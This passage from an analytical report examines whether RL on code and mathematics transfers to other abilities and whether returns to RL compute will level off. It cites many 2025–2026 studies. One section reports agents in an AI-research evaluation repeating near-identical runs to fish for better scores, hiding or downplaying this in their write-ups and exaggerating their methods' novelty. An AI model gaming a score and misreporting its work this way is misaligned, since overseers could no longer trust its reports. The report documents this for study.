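| Checking its work and backing out of a failing approach | Any long reasoning, including mathematics without tools |
| Keeping track of state, such as the value of each variable | Predicting a program's output, and long tasks in which each action affects later ones |
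| Using tools | Agent tasks, especially those with similar tools |
| Recovering from errors | Tasks where the agent sees the result of an action and can try again |

If the elicitation view is right, training should instead improve performance on subjects that are common in pretraining data, whatever the training problems were about, and improve it little on unfamiliar ones.

### From software repair to other reasoning

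In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on real bug reports for 1,600 steps. The reward measured how closely a response's text matched the human patch, from 0 to 1, with −1 for a response in the wrong format. They gave another copy of the model supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions to the same bug reports, mixed with general coding and conversation data. They then tested the original model and both trained copies on other tasks.

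| Test | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| Writing code with libraries (average of two versions) | 28.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% |
| Working out a program's input | 60.5% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| Predicting a program's output | 61.9% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
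| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

Most of the 10.5-point gain in mathematics came from better following of format instructions. When the grader also accepted answers in another common format, the gain shrank to 2.8 points, and SFT's loss of 9.2 points became a gain of 0.8.

Wei and colleagues concluded that SFT made the model worse on average outside its training task, while RL made it better. If the five areas (short functions, libraries, program behavior, mathematics and general knowledge) count equally, SFT lowered the average by 1.3 points with the strict mathematics score but raised it by 0.7 with the lenient one. RL raised it by 5.4 points with the strict score and 3.8 with the lenient one. RL therefore transferred better with both scores, but whether SFT did harm overall depends on how strictly the mathematics score treats answer format.

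The large gains in predicting what programs do are consistent with better tracking of state. But SFT improved output prediction almost as much, so RL wasn't necessary for that gain. None of these gains required execution feedback, because the reward was based on comparing text.

### Between mathematics and code

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained two models, first on about 49,000 mathematics problems and then on 8,520 programming problems graded by tests. Both starting models were versions of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

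| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, starting model | 55.5% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| 7B, after mathematics RL | 65.9% | 52.5% | 44.4% |
| 7B, after code RL as well | 66.9% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| 14B, starting model | 69.7% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| 14B, after mathematics RL | 76.6% | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| 14B, after code RL as well | 75.7% | 63.9% | 61.1% |

Training on mathematics alone raised the coding scores by 6.8 and 5.5 points. It helped with every topic in the coding test, most of all with mathematical ones such as counting problems. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports the same effect with a stronger starting model.

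Code RL, by contrast, changed the mathematics scores by no more than a point. This doesn't show that transfer runs only from mathematics to code, because the mathematics training came first and may already have produced any gains that code training could have.

Some of RL's contribution to coding may therefore come from verifiable rewards that involve no code. These rewards are also faster to compute. Chen and colleagues could check 1,024 mathematics answers in about 4 seconds, but needed more than 9 minutes to check the same number of programs.

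Fine-tuning on solutions from a single domain seems to transfer less well than RL. OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, which another project had fine-tuned only on mathematics solutions, scored 76.3% on AIME 2024 but 19.3% on LiveCodeBench. The two projects used different data and starting models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Which subjects benefit

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a broader experiment, Guru, described in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one of six areas at a time, then tested each model on all six.

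Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training examples came from other areas, while performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" mostly improved only with training on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which probably included far more mathematics, code and science. Training on other subjects also helped more on easy tests than on hard ones. It readily improved scores on HumanEval's short programming problems but did much less for the harder LiveCodeBench. These results fit the elicitation view well.

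Training on writing programs barely helped the model with the simulation tasks, which ask what a Python program will output or which input would produce a given output. This is some evidence against the idea that coding teaches a model to track state. Training on code also made the model's answers shorter, while training on mathematics and science made them longer. Longer answers would be more likely if code RL mainly taught a model to check its work and backtrack. However, the training runs were short, and the simulation problems were among the hardest in the test.

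Cheng and colleagues also found that training on harder mathematics problems can weaken transfer to coding. They trained the smaller model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, then repeated the run with mostly hard ones. Compared with the mixed problems, the hard ones raised its best AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered its best HumanEval score from 82.3% to 73.1%, and HumanEval accuracy collapsed partway through the run. Training on a mixture of all six areas avoided most such trade-offs and generally matched or beat training on one area alone.

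In the main comparison, the researchers kept the version of each model with the best average score across the test tasks. This favors versions with broad gains and can hide losses that appear later in training.

### Gains that only look like transfer

Cheng and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Shao and others in which RL made models better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong. The effect was strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. Both Guru and the AceReason experiments used models built on Qwen, so part of the apparent transfer from code could be a response to RL of any kind. A useful control would be to train the same model on the same code problems with random rewards and subtract the resulting gains. This objection applies less to the SWE-RL experiment because it used Llama.

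Leaked test questions cause a related problem. If a model has already seen a mathematics problem and its answer, training on code may only make it better at retrieving that answer. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) searched about 9 million examples from public post-training datasets for overlap with the benchmarks they planned to use. They removed 4,187 examples, of which 3,321 matched Terminal-Bench 2.0. The confirmed leaks in mathematics were mostly copies of AIME 2024 problems, some with small changes in format. Pretraining data is much larger and harder to search.

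### From coding agents to other work with tools

Two Chinese developers report opposite results for coding agents. Xiaomi trained its model on about 120,000 coding environments, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says the model also improved at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that RL limited to code and search didn't improve scores on three tests of general tool use, including Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service. In the same report, RL on artificial general-purpose agent tasks improved those scores substantially.

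Xiaomi's evidence comes from the training curves of one model, so training for as long on other tasks might have helped as much. DeepSeek's comparison is more direct, but the models it compared may have differed in other parts of their training.

Xiaomi's training method also suggests that transfer has limits. The company trained separate specialist models in areas such as coding, search and mathematics, then distilled them into one model. It did this partly to avoid what it calls the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. The combined model scored 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the coding specialist's 74.2%, but its creative-writing score fell from 90.1% to 86.2% during distillation.

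Transfer within software work is much better established. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding and terminal tasks built by their employer, Surge AI, which sells training data. The model earned credit for each requested check it passed, but none if it broke an existing test. It improved on all six benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points, including two that used unfamiliar agent software. On SWE-Marathon, where agents may spend hours building a complete system, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1 before training.

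Mehta and colleagues compared transcripts from before and after training. One task listed 20 requirements for a web feature. The original model built nearly all of it but defined two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 tests, while the trained model passed all 137. Another task was to write a program that unpacks compressed files, with no existing program to test it against. The trained model first wrote a program to compress files so that it could create test cases with known answers.

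Habits like these could help with many kinds of work. But the researchers concentrated on tasks that only the trained model had solved, where its methods would look better. They also did not test the model outside coding and terminal work.

A model can apparently learn similar habits without training on coding tasks. Another Surge AI study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), trained a model on long office tasks with no software engineering. The model's score rose by 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.8 on Terminal-Bench 2. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) suggests that the model became more reliable at using knowledge from pretraining, because it got better at setting goals, keeping to them, tracking the state of its work and verifying results.

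In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), also from Surge AI, training a model on customer support tasks raised its score from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a test with 32 applications. Long tasks with checkable results may therefore matter more for transfer than code itself. All these positive results come from a company that sells such tasks, so independent replications would be valuable.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, saw similar changes when they trained the open model gpt-oss-20b separately on three kinds of work. Its success rate rose from about 11% to 43% on software repair, from 22% to 52% on web research and from 48% to 55% on general tool use. In each case, its responses became much longer as it learned to investigate before acting. The researchers didn't test whether training on one kind of work improved performance on the others.

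### When little transfers, or scores fall

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did run that kind of test in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They trained small Qwen models in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments included online shopping, web search and a simulated household, but no coding. Across all ten runs, scores rose by an average of 46 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the other four.

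The gains were smaller when the new environment required different knowledge or presented its information and possible actions differently. BabyAI, a simple grid world, gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, but the shopping environment, WebShop, does not. After training in BabyAI, the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. The larger model may have come to depend on the list, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training.

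Xi and colleagues got better results by training in several environments, either together or one after another. Models trained in sequence forgot little of what they had learned earlier. Chang and colleagues' eight-stage training of Rufus-Air was similarly stable. The model scored 87.4% on the 2026 AIME after the mathematics and reasoning stage and 86.7% after six more stages, two of them devoted to coding. On SWE-bench Verified, it reached 67.8% after its coding-agent stage but ended at 65.6% after further training on search and human preferences, solving 11 fewer tasks.

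The reward can matter as much as the tasks. *TIER* (2026) describes versions of Qwen3-8B trained on the same 1,240 tool-use examples with different rewards, then tested on a separate benchmark of function calls. The original model scored 64.3%. One reward raised this to 68.9%, and another lowered it to 37.3%. When the right response was to call no function, the worse model scored 0.8%, compared with 79.1% for the original model. Training can therefore fail to transfer because of the reward, even if the tasks teach something useful.

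### What the uneven abilities of frontier models show

Leading models are much better at some kinds of work than others, as Jason Wei's verifier's law predicts. This unevenness rules out the most optimistic view of transfer, that enough training on code would raise every ability to the same level.

Comparing a model's gains in coding and other work doesn't show how much transfer there has been. Suppose a model gains 40 points in coding and 10 in office work. All 10 points could come from training on coding tasks, or they could come entirely from better pretraining or training on office work. Barber and Denain found that training on business tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, was growing quickly, so progress in office work is weak evidence of transfer from code.

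Their interviewees' impressions don't settle the question either. One founder of a company that makes RL environments said that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the coding gains that Chen and colleagues measured. The founder may have been thinking of agents, while the AceReason tests used short programming problems. To measure transfer in a frontier model, a lab would have to train two copies with the same amount of RL, leave coding tasks out of one, and compare the two on non-coding tasks.

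## Whether progress from execution feedback will continue or level off

Labs started with very little reinforcement learning (RL) and multiplied the computation they spent on it many times over in a few years. If that growth produced much of the progress in coding, progress could slow once RL takes up a large share of a lab's budget. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, made a detailed case for this in October 2025. With the particular problems of long tasks added, the argument runs as follows:

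1. Each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation spent on RL by a large factor.
2. Early increases were cheap only because RL began as a tiny part of the cost of training.
3. The tasks that models still fail are mostly long ones, on which each attempt costs more and teaches less.
4. Better algorithms, pretraining and tasks won't make up for these rising costs.

Conclusion: progress from execution feedback will soon slow sharply.

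### How Ord read OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's scores on the AIME mathematics competition. The scores rise with the computation used for RL in one graph, and with the computation the finished model uses on each answer (inference compute) in the other. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. OpenAI had removed the numbers from these axes, but Ord judged that each covers a factor of almost exactly 100.

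A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL therefore adds roughly half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about 10,000 times as much of it.

The figure is approximate. Using the rounded scores instead of an exact half gives a factor of about 4,300. A later chart, from the launch of o3, shows the score rising from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL, which gives a factor of about 7,400. The two charts agree reasonably well, but both come from the same company and report scores on the same mathematics competition.

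Ord's evidence on code is less direct. On SWE-bench, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. That fits the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, which Ord had to assume.

Even a straight line on such a chart means steeply diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points, the next 16 points require nine times as much compute as all the RL before them. RL can therefore become too expensive to continue even if each tenfold increase still adds the same number of points.

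### Why the early increases were cheap

Suppose RL starts at 1% of the computation used for pretraining, and pretraining stays the same size.

| RL as a multiple of pretraining | Total training computation | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% to total training computation, while the fourth multiplies it by more than nine. Ord thinks o1 and o3 were near the top of this table. The few public figures are consistent with RL having started small. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much computation for RL as for pretraining. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its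 model Grok 4 had used about as much for RL as for pretraining.

Ord estimated that labs had by then increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by a million but improve models only about as much as one step between GPT generations, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. He based the comparison with GPT generations on two estimates: matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining takes about 1,000 times as much inference, and RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference. He thought one more tenfold increase in RL might produce another jump beyond GPT-5, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling."

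The second premise is the strongest part of the argument because it holds regardless of the curve's slope. Once RL makes up most of the cost of training, spending on it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. How much this slows progress depends on the other premises.

### Why long tasks are harder to learn from

Ord's curves come from mathematics problems, while coding agents increasingly work on tasks that take people hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure of how well models handle such tasks, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure that METR's David Rein explained in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

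Longer tasks allow fewer attempts for the same computation. A trillion tokens are enough for 100 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, but only a million attempts of a million tokens each. Each attempt also takes more time. When Cui and colleagues trained a model on hardware repairs, each update took 7.2 hours on average, so 90 days of training at that pace would allow only 300 updates. Asynchronous training can raise this number.

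On longer tasks, the reward comes later and has to cover more decisions. Suppose a task's score depends equally on many independent decisions. With ten times as many decisions, each one accounts for a tenth as much of the variation in the score, so a trainer needs roughly ten times as many attempts to tell whether any one of them helped. Each attempt also takes about ten times as much compute, so the total rises about 100-fold. Real training should need less than that, because a useful habit, such as running the tests before submitting, comes up in thousands of different tasks, which gives training many chances to reinforce it.

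Grading also becomes harder, because a day's work on a large system involves many design choices that tests don't check. Learned judges can reward intermediate steps, but they make errors too.

However, longer tasks become usable for training as models improve. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. With a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, it would complete a task ten times that long about once in 1,000 attempts, and a group of 64 attempts would have only a 6% chance of containing a success. If the time horizon doubled, the success rate on the same task would rise to 3% and the chance of a success in the group to 87%. A task that had given almost no signal would then be good for training. The third premise therefore implies that RL will be more expensive, but not that there is a fixed limit on the length of task a model can learn.

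### Cheaper inference and better algorithms

Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It agrees that RL helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users pay for every time, but it expects the price of any given level of ability to fall quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the overall cost fell only about threefold in eight months.

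Epoch AI estimated that the cost of using a model to do a given task generally falls five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Part of this saving comes from distilling large models into small ones. Epoch AI cautions that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work, so the true fall in cost may be smaller.

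This answers Ord's worry about users' costs better than his worry about training. RL consists largely of generating attempts, so faster chips and more efficient software make it cheaper too. But a lab that wants to improve its best model has to generate attempts with that model, not with a cheap copy of last year's, so it gets only part of the saving.

Epoch AI also objects to the 10,000-fold figure. It considers a few points on a chart without numbers too little evidence for a firm estimate, and points out that a better algorithm can change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their method, ScaleRL, gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in computation. If a new method doubled the slope on OpenAI's chart, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL instead of 10,000 times as much. The experiments used far less computation than o1 or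 o3 did, so although they show how sensitive Ord's estimate is to the slope, they don't provide a better one.

### What sets the ceiling of a training run

Khatri and colleagues, who did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how RL improves a model as training continues. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured its pass rate R on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

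R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation used so far, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1.

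| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

From 1,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, this run gains the same amount from each tenfold increase, as on OpenAI's charts, but the next gains only a fifth as much. Ord also thinks OpenAI's straight lines are probably the middle of such a curve.

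Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results closely followed the fitted curve. The run lasted 7,400 updates without becoming unstable.

Their most useful finding for Ord's argument is that the ceiling depends on the training method. One program generated the attempts and another updated the weights, and rounding errors made the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. This distorted the ratio ρ that GRPO uses to correct its updates. When the researchers calculated the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A developer who hadn't found this problem could easily have mistaken the lower ceiling for the limit of RL.

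Changing the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, also raised the ceiling by a large margin. Other choices, including the selection and order of tasks, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does and Dr. GRPO doesn't, made little difference. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a lab that chose its method based on such runs could see progress level off where another method would have kept improving.

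A better starting model can matter even more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, reports that a much larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL computation and then passed it. It also reports that the S-shaped curve held separately for mathematics and code when the researchers trained on both.

Each curve applies to one model and one set of training tasks. A lab that starts from a better pretrained model or adds harder tasks begins a new curve, possibly with a higher ceiling, so results can keep improving from run to run even if every run levels off. This is the main weakness of the fourth premise. Cognition's gains from further training of the Kimi models fit this pattern, as do the chess experiments, in which better pretraining made RL more productive.

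Early in a training run, it is hard to predict where the run will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more computation than is available for most runs. Until then, a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits the data about as well as an S-shaped curve. In mathematics, both kinds of curve gave reliable predictions for up to twice the computation used to fit them. Predictions for coding and planning varied more because training was noisier. Ord's forecast concerns increases of tenfold and more, well beyond the range of these tests.

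### What happened by late 2026

METR found in a 2025 paper that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that rate, it would have reached about two hours by November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes, more than twice that, although estimates for such long tasks have wide margins of error.

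A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were progressing fast on abilities relevant to AI research, and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. Measuring a time horizon of several days requires tasks that take people several days, along with reliable estimates of how long people need. Time horizons could therefore appear to stop growing simply because evaluators have run out of hard tasks.

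METR also studied progress inside Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. The baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, included the rapid early growth of RL.

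According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when the data include other labs' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to help from AI, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Few outsiders had expected this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. It also reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

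AI assistance is a possible answer to the fourth premise, because it could help labs find better training methods faster than RL becomes more expensive. But the assistance has to be very large. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because growth in training compute hasn't sped up. If research depends equally on labor and on computation for experiments, its speed rises with the square root of labor, so researchers would need to get four to nine times as much done. The same pace requires still more as the easier ideas run out, and Cotra's rough guess for the current figure is ten times. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without access to the unredacted assessment.

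These results count strongly against a general slowdown by late 2026, but they don't show that RL still gives good returns. METR had access to separate data on pretraining, RL and computing power, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Better pretraining may explain a good part of the acceleration. Ord had described the growth of pretraining as stalled, but OpenAI's figures on predicting unseen code improved much faster in 2026. His claim that RL was becoming too expensive could therefore be right even though overall progress didn't slow.

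OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives figures for more practical work that its staff handed to coding agents, in this case research tasks. The table shows the estimated share of these tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
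|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. If the tasks were otherwise comparable, the length of task that agents could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that the tasks may not have been comparable, because researchers may have changed what they delegated. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the model if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, but the figures would understate progress if they delegated harder work as agents improved.

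Success rates also varied by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. On a simple version of the checkability view, agents should do well at writing serving code, since it can be tested and its speed measured. The difference may reflect how hard each kind of task is, or how much an agent needs to know about OpenAI's own systems.

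### Research that is harder to check

AI agents could keep improving at well-defined tasks while progress on less well-defined work remained slow. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can carry out a whole research project, from having an idea to analyzing the results. In the first version, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the agents' techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

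By a generous estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye excluded gains that broke the rules of the task and accounted for the method's slower training. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement also seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

The agents did have an automatic score to aim at, and both exploited it. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points with no real improvement. Claude Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Both also exaggerated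 how new their methods were. A reward based on the final score alone would have reinforced this behavior.

The models lacked ideas, but they also had trouble carrying out a known one. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about SDPO from their training data, but neither matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several failed experiments.

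InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention, and a published success is a demanding standard because most human research ideas fail too. But a second test with a different design had a similar result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computation. The agents did all the engineering without help but, according to the researchers who wrote the papers, made little progress on the questions.

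Models seem capable of new ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions that a computer can check. Mathematical and experimental research both require invention, but a proof checker can confirm that a theorem holds, while nobody has a comparable check for whether a question is worth asking or an experiment supports its conclusion. This difference supports the checkability view's account of where models improve fastest. It also fits the measurement view, which holds that progress may carry over slowly to work without such checks.

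OpenAI's researchers described a similar division of labor. In interviews summarized by The Rundown AI, they criticized the agents' research judgment and said that people had come up with the ideas OpenAI sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that the agents' judgment may improve, although OpenAI sells Codex and so has an interest in promoting it.

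### Three meanings of a plateau

People who predict a plateau may mean that test scores will stop rising, that extra RL will stop producing worthwhile gains, or that models will stop becoming more useful for software work. Each can happen without the others, and different observations by the end of 2028 would be evidence for each.

| What levels off | Evidence for a plateau | Evidence against it |
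|---|---|---|
| Test scores | The best scores on new, carefully checked benchmarks stay flat for a year while many tasks remain unsolved | Each new benchmark fills up about as quickly as the last |
| Returns to RL compute | Tenfold more RL on the same starting model brings much less than the previous tenfold increase did, even with new tasks and stable training | Gains per tenfold increase stay the same or grow on better starting models |
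| Useful software work | Agents stop improving on a fixed set of real assignments, and maintainers accept no more of their changes, while test scores keep rising | Acceptance rates and unaided completion of the same assignments keep rising |

A flat score on SWE-bench Verified would be very weak evidence that progress had leveled off, because so few of its tasks remain unsolved. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has more room for improvement, but it has only 66 tasks, so the best score of 67.2% has a standard error of almost six points. A year without apparent progress on that benchmark alone could be due to chance. The unsolved tasks would also need to be checked for faulty tests.

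Returns to RL compute are the most direct test of Ord's argument and the hardest to observe. A lab would have to publish results for the same starting model at several RL budgets, preferably on coding tasks unlike those used in training. It would also have to try more than one training method, since Khatri and colleagues' rounding problem looked just like a natural ceiling. Changes in spending would be weaker evidence. If leading labs moved computation from RL back to pretraining and bought fewer RL environments, they would probably have found that RL was yielding smaller gains, though they might also have found that pretraining had become a better use of computation.

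Measuring **useful software work** requires a fixed standard, because people change what they delegate as agents improve. OpenAI could give its March 2026 assignments to each new agent, which would separate the effect of better models from the effect of better delegation. METR could repeat its study of maintainers with newer models and larger code changes. The number of software releases is a less reliable measure, because it also depends on how much code people can review.
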